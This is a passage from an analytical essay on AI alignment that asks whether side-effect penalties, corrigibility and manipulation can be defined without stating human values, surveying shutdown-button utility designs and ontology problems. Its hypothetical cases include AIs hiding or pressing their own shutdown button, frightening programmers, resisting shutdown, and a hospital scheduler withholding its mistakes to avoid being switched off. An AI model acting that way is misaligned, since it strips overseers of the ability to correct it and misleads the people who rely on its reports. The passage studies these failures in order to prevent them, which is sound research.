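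In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure, attainable utility preservation. The AI has a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and it is penalized for any action that raises or lowers its ability to achieve them compared with doing nothing. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anyone's values. In small simulated worlds, randomly generated goals were enough to make the AI avoid some damaging side effects.

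This is a better answer to the objection if the main worry is an AI that acquires too much power. Taking over a power station would make an AI better at almost any goal, so even random goals would produce a large penalty, and nobody has to specify what is wrong with taking over power stations. But the measure depends on what the AI could achieve, not on what happens to people. If the cancer cure left a patient permanently joyless, the AI could pursue most of its auxiliary goals as well as before, and the penalty would be close to 0. A designer could add a goal about the patient's mood, but she would be supplying one of the values that the measure was supposed to do without.

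Choosing a baseline raises the same problem as choosing the default in a definition of harm. Krakovna and colleagues consider a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, moving toward someone who is about to eat it. If the baseline is the state in which the AI started, eating the sushi is an irreversible loss, and the AI has a reason to stop the person. In another of their examples, a vase will fall off the end of a belt unless the AI removes it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI never acted, the vase would have broken, so after rescuing it the AI has a reason to put it back. Under the same baseline, an AI that had cured someone's cancer would have a reason to let her die of something else.

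One solution is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the AI has rescued the vase, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the AI has no reason to put it back on the belt. But if the AI knocks over a candle and starts a fire, the fire also becomes part of the baseline, and the penalty gives the AI no reason to put it out. Putting out the fire and returning the vase to the belt would both undo an effect of the AI's own actions, but people want it to do only the first, because the fire is bad and the rescue was good.

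## Defining corrigibility and manipulation without stating human values

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge of it. Measures of side effects were meant to avoid relying on anyone's values, but the choice of baseline and description reintroduced them. Corrigibility might avoid this problem, because letting people correct a system seems to mean the same thing whatever those people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers who introduced the term, conjectured that corrigibility has a compact core that does not depend on the details of human values. If so, humans, aliens, and an AI building another AI would all be looking for the same thing if they wanted a corrigible AI.

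If he is right, someone could write nearly the whole definition in advance, so corrigibility is a favourable test case for the placeholder strategy. If the part written in advance needs a value judgement even here, definitions of richer concepts will probably need one too.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, began with a four-part informal definition. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

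An AI that is unsure what people want, like the machine in an assistance game, can still fail to be corrigible. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people by switching it off. The AI is unsure only about how to satisfy people, so its uncertainty doesn't cover the programmers' mistake of making satisfaction the goal.

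### Two utility functions and a compensating bonus

Soares and colleagues study a small version of the problem. An AI takes an action *a*, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI then takes a final action. The designers have written a normal utility function, U_N, that rewards doing the AI's task, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

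This design gives the AI a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose completing the task is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 2, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button. Waiting then has an expected utility of 6. If hiding the button lowers the chance of a press to 10 per cent but reduces the value of completing the task to 9, hiding it has an expected utility of 8.3. If a shutdown is worth 20 instead, waiting has an expected utility of 15. The AI can raise that to 18.9 by alarming the programmers until they are 90 per cent likely to press, even if this also reduces the value of completing the task to 9.

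A technique called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong devised, adds a compensating term:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(*a*) if somebody does, where

f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*].

The term gives the AI the same expected utility in both cases. In the example, waiting is now worth 10 and either trick is worth 9. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI with this utility function acts to maximise U_S once someone presses the button, and never gives up utility to make a press more or less likely.

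They also prove that the design fails in other ways. Before the button press, the AI acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and is certain nobody will press. If it writes software for automatic cranes, it won't accept any inconvenience to make them obey a shutdown command. It may also press the button itself. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises that to 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

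The compensating term and the switch between the two functions are fixed. U_N is an evaluative placeholder, which the programmers fill with a first and possibly faulty attempt to state their goals. The theorems hold for any U_N, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's conjecture.

Soares and colleagues explain why U_S needs more than a description of shutdown. If an AI in the middle of a construction project stops all its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first dismantles what it has built, parts of the AI have to keep running for hours or days. Someone must decide which of these is a proper shutdown, and that depends on how bad the danger and the delay are. Someone must also decide how much effort the AI should spend on staying shutdownable. Requiring this "at all costs" could lead it to waste valuable resources on checking the button over and over.

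The formulas also leave manipulation undefined. The proofs use actions that reduce expected utility under U_N and change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, but Soares and colleagues say this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an AI might take extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, which reassures the programmers. This would lower expected utility under U_N and make a press less likely without manipulating anyone.

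A later variant, causal indifference, has the AI maximise

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

Here "do" means that the calculation sets the button one way or the other, regardless of what the AI did earlier. The AI then prepares for both cases, so it has a reason to make the cranes stoppable and no reason to influence the decision. But Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that it also has no incentive to inform the human properly.

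### Control relative to the user's true values

Carey and Everitt propose a definition of their own, which they call shutdown instructability. It concerns how the AI behaves, not what it intends. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests a shutdown, and S = 0 that the AI and any agents it has created do shut down. U is the human's true utility, I is the information she has, and U₀ is what her utility would be if the AI shut down. The definition has three conditions:

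- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0.

An obedient AI always shuts down on request. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever shutting down is the better option given her information, and the AI has to act so that she stays vigilant. A cautious AI does not make itself indispensable. Without this condition, the AI could take over a city's power supply in a way that would make switching it off a disaster, and a vigilant human would then leave it running.

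Carey and Everitt prove that if an AI meets all three conditions, the human's expected utility is non-negative, where 0 is neutral. Whenever continuing is worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good on average as shutting down, and caution guarantees that shutting down is no worse than 0.

Another of their theorems, which holds whatever the human values, comes closer to the conjecture. It concerns hypothetical changes in her values together with the way she acts on them. An AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, for every such change that leaves her vigilant, she does at least as well with the AI as she would by shutting it down.

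An AI that knows its user's values can fail this test even while it serves her well. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out whether she really wants to keep talking, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. This gives her what she wants, but if she came to care only about the chatbot obeying her, disobeying would no longer serve her.

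The conditions for vigilance and caution both contain U. Carey and Everitt call these concepts value-laden and say that obedience is not, although an obedient AI still needs the concept of shutdown. They also note that a designer who had U could simply build an AI that maximises it, whereas corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in U. The definition divides cleanly into separate conditions for judging designs, but it is much less useful as an instruction to a machine, because the machine would need U, which designers don't trust themselves to write. Carey and Everitt suggest aiming for something close to vigilance and caution by other means, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan or training an AI to keep its effects small or reversible.

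### Power averaged over possible values

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms describe an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. They contrast this with loading values into the AI in advance. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said the AI should have no moral values at all, not even a goal of avoiding harm.

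In 2024 Harms proposed a way to measure a principal's power without knowing what she values. Imagine drawing two sets of values, v and v′, at random from a fixed distribution Q. In outline, the measure is

power = E[v(outcome) if she acts on v] − E[v(outcome) if she acts on v′].

In both terms, v scores the outcome, and everything except her action responds to her as it would to someone with values v′. Her power is therefore high if outcomes depend on what she does, and 0 if they depend only on what other people know about her.

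Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. If her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two dishes at random, her power over her dinner is about 31. If they always bring what she orders, it rises to nearly 57. If they ignore her orders and read her body language so that they always bring her favourite, she eats better, but her power is 0 because she no longer controls what she is served.

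The AI's corrigibility score is then the product of two factors. The first is how much power the principal gains compared with what she would have if the AI did nothing. The second is how similar her values are to what they would have been in that case.

This is the most ambitious of these attempts to keep the principal's own values out of a definition. Criterion A uses the user's utility function, while Harms averages over all possible utility functions. His definition still involves some choices. He gives simpler values more weight, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, and puts all values on a scale from −100 to 100. The similarity factor also refers to the principal's actual values. Harms accepts that the AI needs at least a rough understanding of these values to avoid disturbing them, but he still thinks it is an advantage that its designers don't need that understanding beforehand.

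He later found a serious mistake in the measure, which a smaller menu can illustrate. Suppose the diner has one of two equally likely sets of values. Under one, pizza is worth 10 and cake 0, and under the other, these are reversed. Under both, a plate of mud is worth −10. A servant who always follows orders gives the diner a power of 5. Another servant brings mud whenever the order matches the diner's real values, and follows the order otherwise. This servant gives her a power of 10, because the mud lowers the term that the formula subtracts. People's orders normally match their values, so this servant would bring a real diner mud nearly every time.

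Harms considered dropping the subtracted term. But then, if the principal's words were ambiguous, the AI might do what would serve most possible values, such as gathering power for itself until she was clearer. He concluded that the formula was useful only as a cautionary tale. The measure is not a successful value-free definition, but its mistake is mathematical and doesn't show that corrigibility depends on values.

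### Safety goals in a strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides the AI's utility function into five separate parts, which he calls heads. They cover deference to the human, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded reward for the task. In outline,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + w₄u₄ + w₅u₅,

where the gaps between the weights are large enough to give the heads a strict order of priority. If each head can score only 0 or 1, for example, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would do. An AI that lies loses 4, and it can't make that up with the 3 it could earn from low impact and the task together.

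Nayebi proves that this design is exactly corrigible in a one-round game in which the AI and the human each see only part of the situation and the human can switch the AI off. He extends the guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that create further AIs. Even if the AI has learned each head with a small error and plans slightly less than perfectly, the probability that it violates a safety property has an upper bound, and the human still benefits overall.

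Here the task reward is the obvious place for the user's wishes, while the other heads and their order belong to the fixed part. The order is a substantial judgement about what matters. If low impact ranks above the task, no improvement in a patient's health can make up for even a small excess of impact. That may be a wise rule for a machine nobody fully trusts, but a patient who would gladly accept the extra impact could object to it.

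Nayebi regards the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough data and generalising from it, and says the risk shifts to the quality of evaluation. For truthfulness, evaluators would have to decide how to judge statements that are true but slanted. Their decision would shape the learned head but would not appear in any formula.

### Choosing which true facts to mention

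All four accounts need to separate informing a principal from manipulating her. Suppose an AI schedules operations at a hospital, and Ana, the director, must decide by noon whether to switch it off for a week of retraining. She has time to read two sentences, and four things are true:

- The AI has cut the average wait by nine days.
- It double-booked a surgeon twice last month, though nobody came to harm.
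- Switching it off would postpone 30 operations.
- A retrained version did better in tests.

If Ana reads about the shorter waits and the postponed operations, she will leave the AI on. If she reads about the double bookings and the test results, she will switch it off. If the AI sends her nothing, she will leave it on because she won't know that anything is wrong.

#### Comparing Ana with someone the AI has not influenced

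A designer could define manipulation as any difference between what Ana does after the AI's message and what she would have done without it. That rule would forbid the AI from reporting its own mistakes, since a report might lead her to switch it off.

Harms's similarity factor is more sensible because it compares values, not decisions. News of a double booking changes what Ana believes without changing what she cares about. But suppose the AI forwards her a letter from a waiting patient every morning, and after a month she cares more about waiting times. The factor penalises the AI whether she has come to appreciate something she had overlooked or the AI has worn her down.

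Harms counts this as a defect because the factor would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who wants to think about her values, and from protecting her against other people's propaganda that she would otherwise fall for. He suggests comparing her values with what they would be if the AI froze for only a moment, which would leave it free to protect her. But a single letter changes Ana very little, and each morning's comparison starts from values that earlier letters have already changed. This is the same difficulty as with the fire that became part of its own baseline.

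#### Restricting the means

The designer could instead forbid lies, threats and bribes, but the AI could still present any pair of facts about the hospital. The designer could also require the AI to include everything relevant. But the scheduling log has thousands of true entries that all relate to the decision in some way, so "relevant" has to mean something like "able to change which choice is better". Whether an entry is relevant then depends on how bad a double booking is compared with a postponed operation, and people can disagree about this even when they agree about every entry in the log.

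Soares and colleagues object more generally to penalties for deception. If an AI has something to gain from changing its programmers' minds, a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover, such as choosing which true facts to mention. They would rather remove the motive. An AI that was indifferent to Ana's decision would have no reason to slant the message, but it would also have no reason to make the message useful. To make it helpful, somebody would have to reward it for informing her well, and would therefore have to define what that means.

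#### Asking for her later view

The designer could instead ask Ana whether she approves once she knows everything the AI knew and how it chose the two facts. But the AI may have influenced her later view too. To rule this out, the designer has to specify that nobody has manipulated her in the meantime, and "manipulated" is the word the test was supposed to define.

It is also unclear why the later view should have more authority. Harms gives the example of a man who, on Monday, would like to wake up on Tuesday wanting to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. If the AI did it anyway, he might be delighted on Tuesday. Harms thinks a corrigible AI would follow the man's instructions and leave his brain alone, even if his distrust is unjustified. This seems right, and it means the man's approval on Tuesday would not make the influence legitimate.

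#### Using her values to judge her decision

Under Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, the message's acceptability would depend on the decision it leads to. They say that an AI that meets their definition cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. But the condition requires only that Ana decide well given the information she has. Suppose the AI is worth 2 to her in nine months out of ten and −8 in the tenth, when it makes mistakes, while a shutdown is worth 0. If it never reports mistakes, every month looks the same to her, and leaving it on has an expected utility of 1, so she counts as vigilant even if she never switches it off. With honest reports, she would switch it off in the bad months and average 1.8. The silent AI therefore satisfies vigilance, and can satisfy the other two conditions, while withholding the information that would have led her to switch it off.

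The obvious repair is to require the message that leads to the best decision by Ana's own utilities, but this would still permit what most people would call manipulation. Suppose she tends to overreact to double bookings, and leaving the AI on is better by her own standards. The AI could then leave out the double bookings to steer her to that choice. But a director is entitled to hear about mistakes in her own hospital, whether or not the news helps her decide. By contrast, it would be normal for a salesman to tell her only about his product's strengths, because she doesn't rely on him for a full report.

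So even if the designer knows Ana's utility for every outcome at the hospital, they still have to make a value judgement about what the AI owes her. The golf shop example required a similar judgement about what the clerk owed his customer.

None of these researchers connects the problem with thick concepts, but the pattern that Elstein and Hurka use for "just" fits "manipulation" quite well. On that pattern, manipulating someone means influencing her in a way that is wrong because of how it affects her ability to judge for herself. People who accept this analysis can still disagree about whether flattery, emotional appeals or a letter every morning count as manipulation.

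### Whether corrigibility is a natural concept

Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, does not rely on a core of corrigibility. Kosoy remarks that "safe" makes sense only if we have more or less well-defined values, and someone sceptical of Yudkowsky's conjecture could say the same about "corrigible". On this view, corrigibility is just a list of things that people with values like ours want from a machine they don't yet trust, rather than a natural concept.

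The 2015 results give the sceptic some support. Soares and colleagues found a tension between two of their requirements. The AI should pursue U_N as usual until someone presses the button, but it should also make an effort to keep its cranes stoppable, which U_N may give it no reason to do. If corrigibility had a simple core, one might expect its parts to fit together more easily.

Harms replies that the safety requirements conflict because researchers tried to build them separately and attach them to another goal. He compares this to growing an animal's organs one at a time and then stitching them together. An AI with a goal such as curing cancer has reasons to resist shutdown, and each safety requirement has to counteract them. An AI whose only aim was to keep its principal in control would have the same reason to repair the button, report its mistakes and build obedient cranes. This explains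 the tension well, but it does not show that "in control" has a value-free meaning. Harms's informal definition says that the AI empowers the principal to fix its flaws "freely", a word he includes to rule out manipulation.

Another defence starts from Yudkowsky's case of an AI that builds another AI. Whatever its goals, the builder would want its helper to work with it as a single system in pursuing them. The rules for doing so, such as reporting accurately and accepting new instructions, might be the same for every builder, which is some reason to expect a common core. But a builder that cared only about results would not object to a helper that slanted its reports whenever this led to better decisions. So these rules would not protect Ana from an AI that hid the double bookings for her own good.

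The most practical reply is that engineers can do without a definition. Harms proposes collecting conservative, uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a narrow range of familiar tasks, and training the AI to be passive outside that range. Ana's case would probably be left out of the collection, because people would disagree about how to label it. Harms also thinks developers may recover more easily from getting corrigibility slightly wrong than from getting a full set of human values slightly wrong, though he has become less confident that they would keep noticing the remaining flaws. When he spoke to Wiblin, he knew of no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested the idea in practice.

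A weaker form of the conjecture survives these objections. Perhaps every corrigible AI keeps its principal's decisions under her control and influences them only in legitimate ways, but what counts as legitimate is left open. The core would still be compact, but "legitimate" would be an evaluative placeholder that none of the four accounts contains and that utilities for outcomes would not fill. Yudkowsky's aliens could fill it very differently from us. If they ordinarily persuaded one another by releasing a scent that changes what others want, an AI that did the same might be corrigible by their standard, though most humans would say it was drugging the aliens.

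## What the value function ranges over

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so someone has to list the outcomes first. Suppose the list for Ana's hospital has a single entry for "Ana leaves the AI on". No utility function over that list can rank leaving it on after an honest report above leaving it on after a slanted one. The list could have a separate entry for each case, but only someone who thought the difference might matter would write it that way.

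Evaluation could therefore shape the fixed part of a definition before anyone fills in any values. Economists and philosophers met this problem in a simpler setting when they asked whether a person's choices were consistent.

### The last apple

A dinner guest offered fruit politely takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. If the only possible outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", no utility function fits her choices, because "nothing" would need a higher utility than "apple" in the first case and a lower one in the second. She also breaks a standard rule of consistent choice: an option someone picks from a large menu should still be their pick from a smaller menu that contains it.

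If the list separates taking the last apple from taking an apple when another remains, all her choices fit utilities of 3 for the last apple, 5 for nothing and 8 for an apple that leaves one behind. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes from cases like this that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

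"The last apple" is a value-free description, since a camera over the table could detect whether an apple was the last one. The camera could also detect which hand the guest used, but nobody would add that to the list. The list includes only the first difference because only that one matters to good manners.

### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome gives a general rule that two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. "Rational" is an embedded evaluation here, because what goes into an outcome's description depends on which preferences are rational.

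Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle. One can break the circle by listing two ways of staying at home:

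home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering.

This seems fair to Maurice, but anyone can redescribe outcomes in the same way. Suppose a man faces three identical glasses of water and, for no reason, prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. He can also say that the first glass is a different outcome when the alternative was the third. One can describe each outcome as an option together with the menu it came from, then assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to everything else. Every possible pattern of choices then maximises a utility function, so the requirement that preferences not be circular excludes nothing.

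Broome infers that redescription must be limited by judgements about which preferences are rational. Cowardice gives Maurice a reason to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, but the man with the glasses has no such reason. Broome was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If coherence means something only once we know which differences can justify a preference, it cannot be the only test of rationality.

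*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the Humean against *Weighing Goods* by pointing out that standard decision theory assumes the representation of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. On this view, Maurice can tell us whether turning down the mountains matters to him, and nobody has to judge whether it should. This is a good defense of decision theory, but it doesn't help someone writing a placeholder definition, who has to produce the representation before they can ask Maurice.

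Another difficulty is that nobody could offer Maurice a choice between the two ways of staying at home, since each depends on what else was available. The theory implies that he prefers the one where he turned down Rome, but no choice he makes could show otherwise. If his utilities must come from his behaviour, that part of his ranking cannot be tested directly.

#### Changing the rule instead of the list

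Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how redescription performs in Sen's examples and in two well-known paradoxes of choice. One of these, the Allais paradox, shows that there is an alternative to lengthening the list. In a standard version, people choose twice:

- £1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
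- An 11 per cent chance of £1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of £5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance in the second. No utilities for the three sums of money fit both decisions. For example, suppose £0 has a utility of 0, £1 million has 10 and £5 million has 12. The second decision fits these utilities, because the 10 per cent chance has an expected utility of 1.2 and the alternative has 1.1. But the gamble in the first choice then has an expected utility of 10.1, which is higher than the certain 10.

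Redescription adds an outcome, "nothing, after turning down a certain million". If regret gives this outcome a utility of −30, the first gamble's expected utility falls to 9.8 and both decisions fit the expected utility rule. Alternatively, one could keep the three sums of money as the outcomes and replace expected utility with a rule that gives extra weight to regret or certainty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to keep expected utility and constrain the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and allows that they may be right.

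In a placeholder definition, whether regret is part of the outcome or part of the rule F determines who decides how much it matters, though for a decision theorist the choice may be mostly a matter of convenience. If regret is part of the outcome, each person can weight it herself. If it is part of F, the designer chooses one weight for everybody, unless F contains a further placeholder like the harm aversion λ that Richens and colleagues use.

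### Too little description or too much

Broome was writing about preferences, but his problem leads to a dilemma for any formal definition of the form C(x) = F(d(x), v).

Suppose two patients have the same operation, with the same pain, recovery and bill. One agreed to it, but the other refused and the surgeon operated anyway. If we want to define mistreatment and d(x) records only pain, recovery and cost, the two cases have the same description, so F(d(x), v) is the same for both, whatever F and v are. The second patient might care about consent more than anything else, but even a perfect survey of her values would not give the two cases different verdicts. For that, d has to record something that differs between them, such as consent.

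We could record more in d(x), perhaps everything, since it is hard to know in advance what will matter. Suppose d(x) is a complete description and v can be any function from descriptions to verdicts. F can then just apply v to the description, so F(d, v) = v(d), and factoring is as trivial as it was when v was a complete list of verdicts.

Two yes-or-no features produce four kinds of case. Each kind can count as mistreatment or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible classifications. The last three columns show three of them.

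| Patient agreed | Operation helped | Consent decides | Result decides | Absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

With four features, there are 16 kinds of case and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifications. With ten, there are 1,024 kinds of case, and the number of classifications has 309 digits. A definition that permits all of them, including the absurd ones, gives no information about which cases are mistreatment.

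The simple definition of harm avoids both extremes because its rule compares two outcomes rather than just looking up a verdict. With three outcomes, A, B and C, there are six ways to choose one as what happened and another as the default. Each case is either harmful or not, so there are 64 possible classifications. A utility function can rank three outcomes in only 13 ways, counting ties, so the definition permits only 13 of the 64. For instance, it cannot classify A as harmful compared with B, B compared with C, and C compared with A. Someone whose considered verdicts formed such a cycle would have a counterexample to the definition.

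The protection disappears if people may redescribe outcomes freely. If "A, when it happened and B was the default" is a different outcome from "A, when it happened and C was the default", and the defaults are split in the same way, the definition permits all 64 classifications again. A useful definition of harm must therefore describe outcomes in enough detail to include consent, if consent matters, but not so much that every comparison has its own outcomes. Broome's rule is meant to set that level of detail, and it relies on a judgement about which differences can justify a preference.

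### Letting the values choose the description

Perhaps the person who supplies the values could also choose the description. She would give her utilities and say which features matter to her, and d would record only those features. The designer would no longer have to guess whether she cares about consent.

This does avoid the dilemma, provided there is a limit on how many features she can choose. Suppose the designer offers four and she may use up to two. Of the 65,536 classifications, two ignore the features, eight depend on exactly one feature and 60 depend on exactly two. She can therefore choose among 70, which is few enough for her verdicts on new cases to prove the definition wrong.

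But the designer still has to choose the four features and the limit, and choosing the limit means guessing how complicated people's concepts are. Suppose a patient thinks that operating without agreement is mistreatment except in an emergency, and that an operation the surgeon knows to be useless is always mistreatment. Her view depends on three features, so it is not among the 70. Raising the limit to three permits 942 classifications, which may include hers, and raising it to four permits every classification.

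The features are a more serious difficulty. If a patient signs a surgical consent form but nobody has told her about the risks, whether she agreed, in the sense that matters, depends on how much a surgeon ought to tell a patient. If "agreed" is on the list of features, the description contains an evaluation that she didn't supply. The designer could list only signatures, words spoken and minutes of explanation, but then no patient could express her view of consent with just two or three features.

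A softer limit would penalise complicated values without forbidding them. Kosoy's measure of agency in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses such a penalty to exclude contrived utility functions. On the same principle, a person's verdicts about operations would support the explanation "she cares about consent" over one that lists each case separately.

How simple something is depends on the language it is stated in, though. "The patient consented" is short in English but extremely long in a language that can describe only sound waves and the movements of pens. Changing the language provably changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long descriptions but a lot for a view that takes two sentences to state. Kosoy is aware that the inferred utility function might depend on the language, but expects it to be fairly stable for strongly agentic behaviour. She conjectured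 that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function, roughly speaking, up to differences of scale. The conjecture was false as she stated it, but she thinks other versions might be true.

### Values about things an agent cannot see

AI alignment researchers ran into the problem of choosing a domain when they looked at AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's utility function depends only on what the agent observes. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology, where an ontology is a list of the things that exist according to a model. She points out that an agent might care how many people suffer from malaria, even though it will never observe most of them.

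An agent whose outcomes are sequences of observations has the same problem as the definition that left out consent. It cannot prefer a world in which a report is honest to one in which the report is forged if the two reports look the same on its screen.

A utility function over worlds can be translated into one over observations by averaging over the worlds that fit each observation, but the average may not match the utility in any of them. Suppose the screen shows no cases of malaria. In nine out of ten worlds that fit this reading, nobody is ill, and in the tenth the reporting system has failed and 1,000 people are ill. If utility is minus the number of people ill, the reading has an average utility of −100, although the true value is either 0 or −1,000. A proof that the agent does well by the translated function therefore applies to a mixture of worlds and may not hold in the agent's actual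 world. Kosoy adds that agents with different senses would have utility functions with different domains, so their preferences could not be called aligned. That would be a problem for Criterion A, under which an AI is judged by its user's utility function.

She proposes instead to make the ontology an explicit part of the values. The ontology is a set of states, with partial rules for how they change and what an observer would see, and rewards attach to those states. Each detailed hypothesis about the world then comes with a translation into the ontology. In effect, v determines part of d.

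An ontology chosen to fit someone's values may also restrict what the agent can believe. Suppose a user values the survival of species, and her ontology assumes that every animal belongs to exactly one species. An AI that adopted this ontology could not conclude that it was looking at a hybrid. Kosoy asks why the real world should match an ontology that only reflects what somebody values. She therefore looks for "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with anything the agent might observe. At first she found it hard to combine this property with values that the agent could learn to satisfy and that did not reduce to observations, but she later reported a way to construct many examples.

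### When the description changes

An agent may later replace even a good ontology. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all, and its utility function then no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

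He proposes to translate the utility function automatically. If U assigns utilities to the old states, and φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones, the agent can value a new state by averaging U over that distribution. He requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference. The procedure searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

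He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends to the ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old interior positions. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, which seems correct.

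De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also has a limitation that doesn't show up in his example, where the agent's goal is at an end of the corridor. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the second position from the left. Under the same φ, the new middle position is worth about 0.5. That might be reasonable if the agent wanted to be fairly near the left end, but not if it wanted to use an electrical socket at the second position, because standing one step away would then be worth nothing. The procedure gives both agents the same answer because it doesn't take into account why they valued the position.

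Doctors faced a comparable problem when mechanical ventilators came into use. Until then, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain activity had nearly always stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which mattered for being alive. A ventilator could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. The structure of the old classification did not determine whether such a patient was alive. People had to ask what they had valued about being alive, and some still disagree. De Blanc suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values in such cases.

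#### The pointers problem

An AI may have to translate between the user's ontology and its own, even if neither changes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this the pointers problem. People's values concern variables in their own models of the world, many of which they infer rather than observe directly. To act on those values, an AI has to find out what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to those variables.

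Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be at peace, but the AI's model of the world contains no ghosts. The AI could conclude that there is nothing to do, or that he really wants the family to keep visiting her grave. A more accurate model would not help the AI choose between these, since the man and the AI could agree about everything except the ghost. The AI needs to know which parts of his wish he would keep if he stopped believing in ghosts, and he may not know that himself.

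Some variables in people's models are thick concepts. If a woman wants her children not to be cruel, the AI has to find cruelty in its own model before her wish can guide it. If McDowell is right, the AI won't find it without grasping the concern behind the word. Wentworth does not make this comparison, and his problem would remain even if McDowell were wrong, because the AI would still need to know which of the many value-free patterns in its model was the right one. But the comparison shows why a designer cannot count on people to express their values in a vocabulary the designer has already fixed.

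### A formalism that excludes some values

A more radical solution is to find a single domain that suits every agent, whatever physics turns out to be. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), propose that values concern computations, so a physical process matters only because of the computations it runs. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, would care about computations that simulate the physics it uses to define diamonds.

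They considered translating each physical theory into the ontology of the agent's values, as de Blanc does, but worried that this would distort the agent's beliefs. Once an agent's basic vocabulary includes paperclips, hypotheses that mention paperclips become short. An agent that favours simple hypotheses might then take seriously the idea that a constant of nature will double if all paperclips are red. Defining values over computations avoids this. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out, it also gives all such agents' value functions the same domain, which makes it easy to define when two agents have the same values.

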